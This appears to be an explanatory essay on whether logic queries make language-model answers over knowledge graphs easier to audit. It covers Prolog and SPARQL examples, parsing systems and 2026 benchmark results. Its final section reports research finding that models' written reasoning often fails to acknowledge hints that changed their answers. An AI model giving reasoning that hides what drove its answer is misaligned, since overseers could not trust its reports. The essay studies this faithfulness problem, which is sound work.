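# Logic queries as a checkable step when language models answer questions over knowledge graphs

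## Knowledge graphs, logic queries and the case for using them

A knowledge graph is a collection of facts stored as triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Santiago, capital of, Chile). It is called a graph because it can be drawn with every person, place or thing as a point and every relation as a labelled arrow between two points. In *Knowledge Graphs*, Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) trace the phrase to at least 1972 and its present use to 2012, when Google announced its own graph. Companies such as Amazon and Bloomberg keep private knowledge graphs. Others are public, such as Wikidata, which volunteers maintain. Wan, Gong and colleagues (2025) report in *π-CoT*, a paper on combining logic programming with language models, that Wikidata had more than 1.65 billion triples in early 2025.

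Getting an answer from a knowledge graph requires a query, a formal expression that a program can run over stored data. Most people cannot write one, but a language model can translate their question into a query. A separate program then runs the query over the graph and returns whatever matches. This second step, called execution, does not involve the language model. Supporters argue that this approach also makes answers easier to check, because the query remains as an exact record of what the program looked for. Whether they are right depends on several factors, and a very small graph is enough to show each one separately.

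### A graph of three films

Prolog is a programming language that a group in Marseille created in the early 1970s. A Prolog program consists largely of facts, and a fact is simply a relation followed by the things it relates. Here is a graph of three invented films:

```
written_by(alder, ana).   directed_by(alder, ben).   release_year(alder, 2012).
written_by(birch, ana).   directed_by(birch, ben).   release_year(birch, 2008).
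written_by(cedar, cal).   directed_by(cedar, ana).   release_year(cedar, 2015).
```

These facts mean that Ana wrote *Alder* (2012) and *Birch* (2008), and Ben directed both. Cal wrote *Cedar* (2015), and Ana directed it. Each fact is one triple with the relation moved to the front. The order inside the brackets matters, since the film always comes first and the person or year second. The names have no meaning to the program. Chappell (2026), in *A Quick Introduction to Prolog*, calls them "just words", so `ana` is a label somebody chose for a particular Ana.

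The simplest query has a yes-or-no answer. Given `directed_by(cedar, ana)`, Prolog finds the matching fact and prints "true". Given `directed_by(cedar, ben)`, it finds no match and prints "false", even though nobody stored the fact that Ben did not direct *Cedar*. Chappell points out that Prolog's result depends on what the program can prove, so a statement it cannot prove comes out as false. Treating every absent fact as false is called the closed-world assumption.

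For a "who" or "what" question, the query needs a variable, a placeholder that the program fills in. Prolog variables begin with a capital letter, so names like `ana` and `alder` begin with a lowercase one. The query `directed_by(cedar, D)` returns `D = ana`.

Now take a question that no single fact answers: "Who directed the films Ana wrote?" The graph has no direct link between Ana as a writer and the directors of her films. The query therefore needs two conditions, with a comma between them that means "and":

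```
written_by(F, ana), directed_by(F, D).
```

F stands for a film and D for its director. F appears in both conditions, so it must have the same value in both. Prolog solves the query as follows.

1. It takes the first condition and looks down the list for a fact that it can make identical to the condition by filling in variables, an operation called unification. The fact `written_by(alder, ana)` fits, with F = alder.
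2. It carries that value into the second condition, which now reads `directed_by(alder, D)`. The fact `directed_by(alder, ben)` fits, with D = ben. Both conditions hold, so Prolog reports a solution: F = alder, D = ben.
3. If the user wants more solutions, Prolog backtracks, which means that it returns to the last place where it had another choice. *Alder* has no second director, so the program goes back to the first condition and tries the next film. F = birch fits, and the second condition again gives D = ben.
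4. The one remaining `written_by` fact has `cal` where the query requires `ana`. It does not fit, and the search ends.

The answer is Ben, which Prolog finds by two routes. Using the same letter for the film in both conditions limits the answer to directors of films that Ana wrote. If the query had used two different letters, as in `written_by(F, ana), directed_by(G, D)`, it would match the director of any film, and Prolog would return Ana as well as Ben.

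### The same query in SPARQL and SQL

SPARQL is the standard query language for graphs in the Resource Description Framework (RDF), a common format for triples on the web. The same question looks like this, leaving out an opening line that spells out what the colons abbreviate:

```
SELECT DISTINCT ?d
WHERE {
  ?f :written_by  :ana .
  ?f :directed_by ?d .
}
```

Variables start with a question mark. The lines between the braces are triple patterns, which are triples where any part can be a variable. A solution replaces the variables with items from the graph so that every resulting triple is in the graph. With ?f = birch and ?d = ben, the two patterns become two stored triples, so this is a solution, and ?f = alder with ?d = ben is another. `SELECT` specifies the variable to show. Without `DISTINCT`, the result would contain Ben twice, once for each film.

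W3C's *SPARQL 1.1 Query Language* (2013), which defines the standard, includes an example with the same structure. The data contain names for two people and mailboxes for three. A query for everyone's name and mailbox, with one shared variable for the person, returns two rows. Carol has a mailbox but no name in the data, so the query omits her without warning. The document also lists the stored triples that produced each row. Such a list is part of what database researchers call provenance, the record of which stored facts produced a result and where those facts came from. For the film query, the list would contain four triples, the `written_by` and `directed_by` facts for *Alder* and for *Birch*.

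SQL, the usual language of business databases, works on tables with fixed columns. If one table had a row per film, with columns for writer and director, the question would need only one condition, that the writer is Ana, because each row already links writer to director. This table stops working once a film has two writers. Hogan and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an imaginary tourism board has to keep redesigning its table of events as it finds events with several names and venues. The solution is to put each relation in its own table. An SQL query then has to join these tables on the film column, and the join does the same job as the shared F in Prolog. The logic is much the same in all three languages, but an SQL query also depends on decisions about tables and columns that a list of triples leaves open.

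### From hand-written rules to language models

Semantic parsing means translating a sentence into a formal expression that a program can run, and it long predates language models. *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding* (Liang, 2016) begins with two early systems: LUNAR, which answered questions about a database of moon rocks, and SHRDLU, which followed instructions in a toy world of blocks. SHRDLU could handle a request to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put it in a box. Both systems relied on handwritten rules that were hard to extend to other subjects.

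The alternative was to have a program learn the translation from examples. Zelle and Mooney (1996), in *Comparative Results on Using Inductive Logic Programming for Corpus-based Parser Construction*, describe CHILL, a system that learned to translate questions into Prolog queries. They collected questions about United States geography from people who knew nothing about the system, and an analyst wrote the correct query for each. For "What are the major cities in Kansas?", the query required each answer to be a city, to be major, and to be in Kansas. CHILL began with a parser that could apply almost any parsing step at any point, then learned from the pairs of questions and queries when each step was appropriate. With 175 or more training examples, it did better than Geobase, a hand-built interface that came with a commercial Prolog product. In its best trial, it answered 84% of new questions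 correctly.

Researchers still use Zelle and Mooney's scoring method, which counts a generated query as correct when it returns exactly the same result as the analyst's query. Researchers now call the analyst's version a reference query, and the share of generated queries with matching results is execution accuracy. Because the measure compares only results, a differently worded query that happens to return the same result also counts as correct. The geography data are still available on the University of Texas' *Welcome to Geoquery!* page, which offers about 800 facts in Prolog and 880 questions with their queries.

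Paying an analyst to write queries is expensive, so the next step was to train parsers without them. Liang explains how a parser can learn from questions paired only with their answers. The parser proposes several candidate queries, runs them all, and shifts its probabilities towards those that return the known answer. In his example, four candidates start with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, and only the middle two give the right answer. Training then moves the probabilities towards 0, 0.8, 0.2 and 0. This method made large datasets cheap to build and, together with broad graphs such as Freebase, extended semantic parsing well beyond geography. But it also rewards any query that returns the right answer, even if the query doesn't match the question's meaning. On the film graph, a parser that translated the question about Ana's films as `directed_by(alder, D)` would get the same credit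 as one that translated it correctly.

Liang also gives the clearest account of why the intermediate expression is useful, which is that it separates understanding the question from knowing the answer. A person can understand "What is the largest prime less than 10?" before working out that it is 7, and a parser can likewise produce a query without any of the facts the query will retrieve. The facts stay in the graph, where the graph's owner can correct them.

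Language models first reduced the number of examples needed to turn questions into formal queries. In *Constrained Language Models Yield Few-Shot Semantic Parsers*, Shin, Lin and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, 200 worked examples for each of eight subject areas, with at most 20 in the prompt for any one question. GPT-3 rephrased each question in stiff English, such as "meeting whose date is jan 2 and whose attendee is alice", which ordinary software then converted into a query. A hand-written grammar blocked any wording that the software would not accept. On questions about restaurants, the method's accuracy of 84.0% matched that of the best earlier system, which had trained on the full set of examples. It came close on calendars (79.2% against 80.7%) but was well behind on social networks (68.7% against 83.8%). On a smaller sample of calendar questions,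 accuracy fell from 82% to 68% when GPT-3 had to write the formal query itself, and to 50% when the researchers also removed the grammar's restrictions.

Newer models need much less of this scaffolding. One prompt in *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs* (2025) simply asks the model to translate "Who developed Skype?" into a SPARQL query for Wikidata and return only the query. *GRASP* (2025) describes a system that needs no worked examples or extra training and works, in principle, on any RDF graph. The paper tests it on seven, including Wikidata and the protein database UniProt. *SPARQL-LLM* (2025) describes a system deployed for public use over a group of bioinformatics graphs, for biologists who may never have seen SPARQL. Checking matters most for these users, but they are also the least able to read the queries the model writes.

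### The same question in free text

A language model need not write a query at all. It can reason in ordinary language and then answer, a practice called free-text reasoning or chain of thought. For the question about Ana's films the output might be:

> Ana wrote two films, *Alder* and *Birch*. Ben directed *Alder*, and he directed *Birch* as well. So the answer is Ben.

This explanation goes through the same two stages as the query and reaches the same name. Anyone who reads English can follow it without knowing SPARQL. Prose can also express doubt, so a model could add that it had left out films that Ana co-wrote. By contrast, Wan and colleagues, who generally favour Prolog, concede that it handles ambiguity poorly and needs an exact formulation to work.

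The model wrote all of the sentences, including the answer, and no other program compared them with the graph. "He directed *Birch* as well" may come from a stored fact, from the model's training text, or from a guess, and the sentence would read the same in each case. The order of the sentences also doesn't establish that the first two led to the third. The degree to which the steps shown produced the answer is called faithfulness, and experiments have found cases in which the written steps did not determine the answer.

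### The case for queries

Users need to know what somebody could do with the query, and calling it "transparent" describes only the record. The same is true of the terms used in two papers. Wan and colleagues call Prolog solutions "verifiable and compositional". Madani, Joseph and Srihari (2023), who turned film triples into Prolog facts much like the ones above, describe their queries as readable and their method as explainable in *Domain Specific Question Answering Over Knowledge Graphs Using Logical Programming*.

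Auditing an answer here means checking its record well enough to find an error if there is one. For a query-based answer, the record consists of the user's question, the query, its result, the matching facts if the system keeps them, and the reply the user saw. For a free-text answer, it consists of the question and the model's prose. Auditability is different from accuracy. A system that is right 99 times in 100 may still give users no way to spot the one wrong answer, while a much less accurate system may make all its mistakes obvious. Auditability also requires more than readability, since a reader can understand every line of a record and still believe a wrong answer.

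If the software works properly, executing a query guarantees only that the result follows from that query and the facts it was run on. Running `written_by(F, ana), directed_by(F, D)` over the nine facts returns Ben, and anyone can run it again to check. To conclude that queries make answers easier to audit than free-text reasoning does, a supporter needs five further premises.

1. The answer depends on the query. The user reads "Ben" because the program ran the query and got `ben`. Had the program returned a different name, the user would have read that one.

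2. The query contains the reasoning that matters. Finding Ana's films and then finding their directors are both steps that the program carries out, visible as two conditions with a shared variable. The model did not work out the hard part beforehand and leave it off the record.

3. The query asks what the user asked. It has the right relations, the right way round, and its `ana` is the Ana whom the user had in mind. The query `directed_by(F, ana), written_by(F, D)` looks very similar and runs without complaint, but it returns Cal, who wrote the film that Ana directed.

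4. The data support the result. Ben did direct *Alder* and *Birch*, and the graph is not missing some other film of Ana's with a different director.

5. A reader can tell when one of these fails. Given the record and a reasonable amount of time, the person doing the checking would notice a reply that ignored the query, a step that the model had taken off the record, a query that misstated the question, or a gap in the graph.

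## How a language model turns a question into a query

Which of these premises fail, and how often, depends on how a system gets from the question to the answer. Most systems go through some version of the six steps below, though many combine several in one call to the model. Some steps are deterministic, which means that the same input always gives the same output, so anyone can repeat them and check. A language model's output can change from one run to the next. For "Who directed the films Ana wrote?", the steps look like this:

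| Step | In the film example | What does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Entity linking | Match "Ana" to `ana` | Software finds candidates and the model usually chooses |
| Choosing relations | Match "wrote" to `written_by` and "directed" to `directed_by` | Model |
| Composing the query | Write two conditions that share F | Model |
| Execution | Find D = ben | Software (deterministic) |
| Repair | Rewrite the query if it fails | Software reports the error and the model rewrites |
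| Wording the answer | "Ben directed both films." | Model, or software that prints the result |

### From the question to the answer

Entity linking means matching a name in the question to one item in the graph. The film graph has only one Ana, but Wikidata has many people called James Brown. *KIF-QA* (Machado, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes how an IBM system handles "Where was James Brown born?" The model first writes a draft triple with a gap in it, ("James Brown", "birth location", "?x"). Ordinary software then searches Wikidata for similar names and finds a musician, a biologist, an actor and others, each with a short description. The model picks the candidates that fit the question. If several fit, the system looks up a birthplace for each. In the paper's example, the results include Barnwell for the musician and Desdemona for the actor.

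A similar question in the test data was about yet another James Brown, a football quarterback born in 1975. The question didn't include enough information to identify him, so Machado and colleagues accepted an answer about any James Brown. That is a fair way to grade the software, but a user who wanted the quarterback would need to see which man the answer was about.

Other systems have the model itself write Wikidata's identifiers, such as Q5950 for the musician. In *Advancing NL2SPARQL via Agentic Workflow Design and Dynamic URI Grounding*, Pawlus, Weich and Nilles (2026) say that models often invent these identifiers. They propose looking them up in the live graph instead.

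The next step is to choose relations. Bhandiwad, Gattogi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Language Models and Knowledge Graphs with Controlled Natural Languages*, used a separate program for entities but left relations to the model. One reason was that people can express a relation in many ways, or leave it implicit. Another was that Wikidata had only about 11,000 relations in May 2024, against more than 100 million items, so a model has a better chance of learning the common relations from examples. The IBM system narrows the choice further by looking up which relations each candidate has in the graph and having the model choose from that list. The software also records whether the candidate is the subject or the object, so the model cannot reverse the triple.

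Many queries still get relations wrong. Soru and Oyewale (2026), in *Towards Researcher Agents for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering*, built a system for DBpedia, a graph extracted from Wikipedia, and scored each part of its queries separately. Across nine versions of the system, accuracy ranged from 0.20 to 0.31 on relations and from 0.79 to 0.86 on operations such as counting and removing duplicates.

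Part of the trouble is that DBpedia often has two relations for nearly the same thing. For "How many unique authors have written science fiction novels?", the reference query used the relation `literaryGenre` and returned 2,892, while the system used `genre` and returned 1,116. Soru and Oyewale consider both queries defensible, but *SPARQL-LLM* points out that the reference query puts `DISTINCT` in the wrong place and so counts an author again for every book. Someone who knows SPARQL well could find that mistake in the query, but to choose between the two genre relations they would also have to know which works DBpedia files under each.

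Once the system has the items and relations, it composes the query. The IBM system answers only questions that need a single triple, so software can fill in a fixed template. For questions that need more than one triple, the model must decide which conditions to include and which variables they share. Conditions can also be lost before the system composes the query. When someone asked the IBM system for a famous person with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, the draft triple included the diagnosis but not the fame, so the query returned many people who were not famous.

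Query execution is deterministic, which makes it the simplest step to check. But public graphs change, so rerunning a query a year later may give a different answer unless someone has kept a copy of the data.

If a query fails, many systems ask the model to repair it. SPARQL-LLM has a validator, a program that checks each query's grammar and compares its triple patterns with the graph's schema, the list of which kinds of item can have which relations. In one example, a user wants a protein's official gene symbol, and the model's query asks for a `label` on a kind of item that has no labels in the graph. The validator reports the error and suggests relations that exist, and the model replaces `label` with `comment`. Within three rounds, this process usually produces a query that runs. *SPARQL-LLM* states that the validator cannot guarantee that the query correctly expresses the user's question.

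Soru and Oyewale's system also runs each draft query and retries until the result is non-empty and has the expected form, or until it runs out of attempts. On the film graph, this would catch `written_by(ana, F)`, which has its arguments reversed and matches nothing. It would not catch the query that returned Cal in place of Ben, because Cal fits the expected form, a director's name. Retrying could also turn a correct result into a wrong one. If someone asks who directed the films Ben wrote, the result should be empty because Ben wrote none, but a system that treats every empty result as a failure may keep changing the query until it returns somebody. *GGC* (2026), a paper on correcting SPARQL queries, argues that researchers have neglected queries that run but are wrong, and concentrates on deciding when a correction is needed.

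The last step is to word the answer. Software can print the raw result, such as `ben`. SPARQL-LLM instead sends the result and the original question back to the language model, which writes a short explanation. The explanation is easier to read, but the user of a query-based system may still be reading free text from a model.

### A perfect score on film questions

Madani and colleagues were early to combine a language model with Prolog in this way, and in 2023 they reported 100% accuracy. They used T5-small, a language model from Google, and MetaQA, a benchmark of film questions with its own graph of 134,741 facts. Each question takes one, two or three steps through the graph to answer. One two-step question closely resembles the one about Ana: "the movies written by [Hilary Brougher] were directed by who?"

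The researchers did not have to write a query for each training question by hand, because MetaQA records the path from every question to its answer. The path for this one is `writer_movie_director`. They split it into `writer_movie` and `movie_director`, then replaced each part with the matching Prolog condition. They also replaced the writer's name with a placeholder, ENT, so that the model would learn the structure of the question and not the name. By these rules, the query for Hilary Brougher's films is:

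```
written_by_reverse(ENT, X), directed_by(X, Y)
```

The relation `written_by_reverse` is `written_by` with the person first and the film second. The researchers added a reversed copy of each of the graph's nine relations so that every query could start from the person or thing in the question and lead to the answer.

MetaQA has 329,282 training questions. Madani and colleagues drew random samples of 100, 250, 500 and 1,000, with equal numbers of one-, two- and three-step questions, and trained T5-small on each sample. Given a new question, the trained model wrote a query containing ENT. Software then put in the right item from the graph, and Prolog ran the query. These are the scores for the three larger samples, next to the best earlier system in the paper's comparison:

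| System | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier system | 97.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 250 training questions | 98.67% | 97.77% | 100% |
| 500 training questions | 100% | 99.33% | 100% |
| 1,000 training questions | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Scores with 100 questions varied so much from sample to sample that the researchers left them out of the comparison. An earlier system had already reached 100% on the longer questions, so the main advance was matching it with very little training data and producing a query that people could read.

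The scores are less impressive than they look, partly because they come from the best of five runs, each with a different training sample. They also measure only hit@1, the share of questions for which a system's top answer is among the answers recorded in MetaQA, which are assumed to be correct. Prolog doesn't rank its answers, so the researchers picked one at random. If a query for the directors of Ana's films returned both Ben and Ana, and only one was correct, it would pass half the time. A query that returned only some of the correct answers, and no wrong ones, would pass every time. For example, if the question were "Which films did Ana write?" and the query wrongly required a release year of 2012, it would return only *Alder* and still get full credit.

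The task was also easy. MetaQA's questions come from templates, so their wording often repeats. Madani and colleagues found three-step questions the easiest to learn because their wording varied least. With only nine relations, the model had far fewer wrong ones to choose from than it would on Wikidata. MetaQA also marks the person or film in each question with brackets, so the system didn't need to do entity linking. The paper acknowledges that the dataset is synthetic and may not reflect the complexity of real questions. The experiment shows that a small model can learn a limited set of question patterns from a few hundred examples, which is useful for a company with a small, tidy graph, but it provides very little evidence about the steps that cause the most trouble on large graphs.

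The paper calls its method "explainable" because running a query returns both the answers and the path that leads to them. That's a reasonable description of the output, but the experiments measured only whether the answers were right. They didn't test whether people would notice mistakes in the queries.

### Three ways to get a query

A developer who wants more control over the query can replace the language model with a handwritten grammar. *LP-LM* (Wu and Liu, 2025) uses one written in Prolog. Its rules describe how English sentences fit together, each with a probability, and the program chooses the most probable reading of a question. "Who runs" becomes `run(X)`, which Prolog matches to the stored fact that Bob runs. Because the process is deterministic, the program will misread a question the same way every time, if it misreads it at all, and a developer can trace the mistake to a particular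 rule.

"No Hallucinations" in the paper's subtitle means only that the answers come from the stored facts. In one test, Wu and Liu supplied the statement that fir trees can grow in human lungs and then asked what can grow in human lungs. LP-LM repeated the statement. Gemini answered that fir trees cannot grow there, and two versions of GPT-4o gave similar answers that also mentioned infections and tumours. Wu and Liu count these replies as hallucinations, although they are more medically accurate than LP-LM's answer. The comparison covers only four prompts and uses each model's first reply. LP-LM handles only simple retrieval, so it probably cannot answer the two-step question about Ana's films. Wu and Liu also admit that adding grammar rules can be tedious.

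Another option keeps the language model but has it write something that people can read more easily than SPARQL. A controlled natural language is a restricted version of English, or of another language, that a program can convert into a query without ambiguity. The stiff English that Shin and colleagues had GPT-3 write for calendar questions was similar. Bhandiwad and colleagues used a controlled language called SQUALL. For "What is the longest ocean in the world?", the SQUALL version is:

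```
which [ocean] has the highest <width>?
```

A deterministic program then turns this logic query into SPARQL. Anyone reading the logic query can see that it uses "widest" for "longest" and can decide whether they agree. The ordinary SPARQL version uses the codes Q9430 for the ocean and P2049 for width, so a reader would have to look up both to notice the change.

To see whether models could write SQUALL, Bhandiwad and colleagues trained several of them on 700 questions and tested them on 300 more, using a measure close to execution accuracy. Zephyr, an open model, scored 58% with SQUALL, 44% with standard SPARQL, and 53% with SPARQL that used names instead of codes. GPT-3.5 scored 48%, 29% and 46% respectively. So most of the improvement came from using names, and the English sentence structure added a smaller amount. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, and a current one may have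 much less trouble with SPARQL.

Readable queries were not necessarily more faithful to the question. When the researchers sorted Zephyr's errors, they found that 19 SQUALL queries and 16 SPARQL queries failed because they did not reflect the question's meaning. SQUALL did better mainly on other errors, such as missing entities and wrong relations. SQUALL may still make errors of meaning easier to spot, as the ocean example suggests, but the experiments did not test how well people read it.

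SPARQL-LLM has the model write SPARQL directly, guided by examples and the graph's schema. The system collects the schema in advance, along with sample questions and their queries, preferably ones that people wrote. When a question comes in, the model breaks it into smaller questions and lists the kinds of thing it mentions. For the gene symbol question, the smaller questions are "Find protein" and "HGNC symbol for protein", and the kinds of thing are proteins and genes. Software then finds the 20 most similar examples for each smaller question and the 15 most similar schema entries for each kind of thing. The model writes the query from a single prompt containing all of this.

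When the researchers also removed parts of the system, accuracy fell most without the examples, and it also fell without the validator. Removing the schema made little difference on DBpedia, apparently because the model's training had already covered some of that graph. The schema mattered more on a private company's graph, which could not have been in the training data. The examples therefore shape the query more than anything else the system supplies, but they do not appear in it. If a sample query uses an unsuitable relation, the model may copy that relation, and a user reading the finished query would not know why it was there.

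### How accurate these systems were in 2026

The best recent comparison is the *Second International TEXT2SPARQL Challenge*. Its organiser, the German research association AKSW, collected the systems' answers in April 2026 and published the results in May. Each system had to answer 50 questions about DBpedia in English and Spanish, and 50 about a company's private graph in English and German. Five teams submitted eight entries, and SPARQL-LLM came first in every category.

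The challenge scored each query by F1, which compares its results with those of the reference query. If T is the set of results from the reference query and G is the set from the generated query, then

F1 = 2 × |T ∩ G| / (|T| + |G|)

where |T ∩ G| is the number of results that both queries return. Suppose the reference query returns Ben, and the generated query returns Ben and Ana. They share one result out of one and two respectively, so the score is 2 × 1 / (1 + 2), or 0.67. Unlike hit@1, F1 penalises both extra answers and missing ones. A system's score is its average over all the questions, so a score of 0.72 does not mean that exactly 72% of its queries were right.

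Smeros, Emonet and colleagues (2026), in *SPARQL-LLM in the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 Challenge*, give the scores for every entry. These are the F1 scores of each team's best one:

| System | DBpedia, English | DBpedia, Spanish | Company, English | Company, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARQL-LLM | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| ARUQULA | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| GRASP | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
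| Liber AI (Soru and Oyewale) | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| IRIS | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

Smeros and colleagues describe SPARQL-LLM as up to 59% more accurate than the second-best system. The 59% is the relative difference between scores of 0.78 and 0.49 on the Spanish questions. On the English DBpedia questions, the lead was 17%.

Better design probably explains only part of the lead. SPARQL-LLM used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while ARUQULA used GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller model. SPARQL-LLM also had the previous year's test questions among its examples. Its developers also tested it on the 2025 questions with models from about the same period as the winners' models. It still scored 24% higher than the winners on DBpedia, so the design does seem to help. Newer models may well raise all of these scores.

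Some of the lost points come from errors in the benchmark. The SPARQL-LLM team reviewed its errors on the 100 English DBpedia questions from 2025. The largest group, 20 cases, came from near-duplicate names in DBpedia, such as two relations both called `origin`. But in 11 cases, the team judged its own query to be better than the reference query. For "When did the Apollo 11 mission land on the moon?", the reference query looked up the launch date. For "Which country has the highest population?", the reference query didn't restrict results to countries and returned Mudikandam, an Indian village with a recorded population of 9.2 quintillion. SPARQL-LLM's query included that restriction but returned the Commonwealth of Nations, which the data wrongly classify as a country.

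None of the 2025 errors involved sorting results or taking the highest value. Models have largely learned to write SPARQL, and they now mostly get wrong the names used in a particular graph. An auditor therefore needs to know more than SPARQL to spot a wrong relation. Meyer (2026) presented ARUQULA after it came second overall. The team's lessons included that models ignore rules and that answers are "not always good", and Meyer concluded that checks are needed.

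### What the users of a public system see

The SIB Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics, which developed SPARQL-LLM, offers it to the public as ExpasyGPT. According to SIB's *About ExpasyGPT*, the system uses sample queries and schema information from five databases, covering proteins, genes, chemical reactions and lipids. The protein database, UniProt, has 190 billion triples. Some questions need more than one database. For example, finding the mouse counterparts of human enzymes that take part in sterol reactions requires one database for the enzymes and another for their counterparts.

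When a user submits a question, the system generates a SPARQL query. The user can run the query, edit it, and like or dislike it, and the developers use these ratings to improve the system. Showing the query before running it helps with auditing because a biologist who knows SPARQL can correct a relation and try again. SIB does not mention showing the stored triples behind each result, so users who want to check those may have to write another query.

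Some answers come without a query. ExpasyGPT "either answers your question directly, or converts it into a SPARQL query", according to its home page, SIB's *ExpasyGPT Beta*. With a direct answer, the user has only the model's prose. The page also includes a warning that the tool may make mistakes.

On UniProt, those mistakes are likely to be common. SPARQL-LLM had an F1 score of 0.414 in its developers' own test of 126 UniProt questions, roughly half its score on the company graph. Some of the bioinformatics queries have ten times as many triple patterns as those in the challenge, and the developers note that they are difficult even for SPARQL experts. The live tool may do better on questions that resemble its examples, because the test withheld the example for each question. But many of its users cannot read SPARQL, so their likes and dislikes show only whether they were happy with the result.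 *SPARQL-LLM* lists a study of user experience as future work.

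## Does the answer depend on the query?

The first premise is that the answer depends on the query. If the answer came from somewhere else, checking the query would be pointless. Researchers call this kind of dependence faithfulness.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes how the model decided, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. They consider it dangerous to confuse the two, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when it has legal consequences. Faithfulness is also different from correctness. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) gives Camburu's definition, which includes a warning against confusing an accurate account of how a model decided with a correct argument for the answer.

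Suppose a model answers "Ben" because Ben directed more films in the graph than anyone else, and then writes that Ana wrote *Alder* and *Birch* and that Ben directed both. What it writes is true and convincing, but it isn't how the model got the answer. Now suppose a system runs the reversed query `directed_by(F, ana), written_by(F, D)` and prints "Cal". The answer is wrong, but the query did produce it, so a reader who notices the reversal has found the cause of the mistake.

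### Testing free-text reasoning

Researchers test where a model's answer came from by changing something and seeing whether the answer changes too, because the model's explanation alone can't establish this. In one method, the researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint presumably influenced it, and a faithful explanation would mention the hint.

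Turpin and colleagues used clues of this kind in 2023 and found that the clues changed models' answers without appearing in the explanations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested six types of hint on two reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews both experiments and extends the second to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions on academic subjects. The hints changed an answer 10,276 times. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

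So some recent models acknowledge hints much more often than the 2025 results suggested, but two of Young's other findings are less reassuring. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to the user's own opinion 53.9% of the time overall, which matters because people often include a guess in their question. A keyword search also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers, so anyone who saw just the final answer would usually miss them. All these percentages are approximate, because the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points when Young classified the same cases in three different ways.

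A second approach is to interfere with the reasoning itself. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues had a 175-billion-parameter model answer eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut off its written reasoning before the first sentence and after each one, and asked for an answer each time. On three sets of science questions, the reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time. On algebra word problems, it did so more than 60% of the time, probably largely because the model needed more help with them. Reasoning raised its algebra score from 28% to 43%, but it got 96% of the easiest science questions right with or without reasoning.

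Lanham and colleagues also inserted errors into the model's reasoning. One problem stated that 30% of a population owned a television and that 24% of those owners had at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model got 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%. In this case the answer clearly depended on the written steps. Larger models were less faithful on most of the tasks, which fits the idea that a model relies on its written steps mainly when it can't answer correctly without them.

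More recently, researchers have tried to measure each step's effect without editing anything. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted small Qwen3 models 50 times from each point in their solutions to maths problems and counted how often they reached the original answer. In one geometry solution, two similar-looking steps both began with "Alternatively, maybe" and raised a possible mistake in the set-up. The first had no effect on the chance of reaching the original answer, while the second, which uncovered a sign error, raised it from about 52% to 94%.

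Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text alone. Capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell far short of the best achievable score. Extra training helped considerably on solutions with wrong final answers, but much less on those with correct ones. People might do better or worse, but the result suggests that an auditor with limited time cannot reliably tell from the text which sentences to check. With a query, the auditor can delete a condition, run the rest, and see what changes.

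### Free-text steps compared with a knowledge graph

All of these experiments used exam questions or maths. The closest test on knowledge graphs is *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2024), which compared models' written reasoning with Freebase. Six models answered questions that take at least two steps through the graph, and wrote their reasoning in a fixed format. Software matched each step to the most similar Freebase triple, then checked whether the triples formed a connected path from the item in the question to the answer. For the film question, the path would go from Ana to *Alder* to Ben.

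The models' answers scored higher than their reasoning, by an average of 15.76 points on the Complex WebQuestions dataset and 16.44 on GrailQA. ChatGPT, for example, scored 49.85 for its answers and 37.13 for its reasoning on Complex WebQuestions, and 23.69 and 4.17 on GrailQA. Most of the errors were factual. The automatic check agreed well with two human experts on a sample of 100 explanations, although it would count a true step as an error if Freebase lacked the relevant fact.

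Nguyen and colleagues call reasoning faithful if the path exists in the graph and leads to the answer. This is a useful test of whether the written steps are true and connected, but it doesn't show how much the answer depended on them. A model that already had the answer could write a valid path to it afterwards, and a false step could be the real reason for a wrong answer. The study still gives good reason to check free-text steps against the graph, though all six models are old by now and newer ones may make fewer factual errors.

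### What running the query guarantees

For a query, a one-word change is enough to show the dependence. Here is the original film query, followed by a version with `written_by` in place of `directed_by`:

```
written_by(F, ana), directed_by(F, D).
written_by(F, ana), written_by(F, D).
```

The first query returns Ben. The second query is for the writer of the films that Ana wrote, so it returns Ana. This follows from how Prolog matches conditions to facts, so it doesn't need to be tested on thousands of questions. Even if the model strongly associates these films with Ben, that association cannot affect the result once the model has written the query.

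Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) turned this property into a general method in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. In the translation stage, a language model converts the question into a chain of reasoning in a formal language. In the problem-solving stage, a deterministic program runs the chain to get the answer. They tested the method on ten datasets from four domains and described it as "faithful-by-construction". In another version of the paper, they write that this division of labour guarantees a faithful explanation of the final answer.

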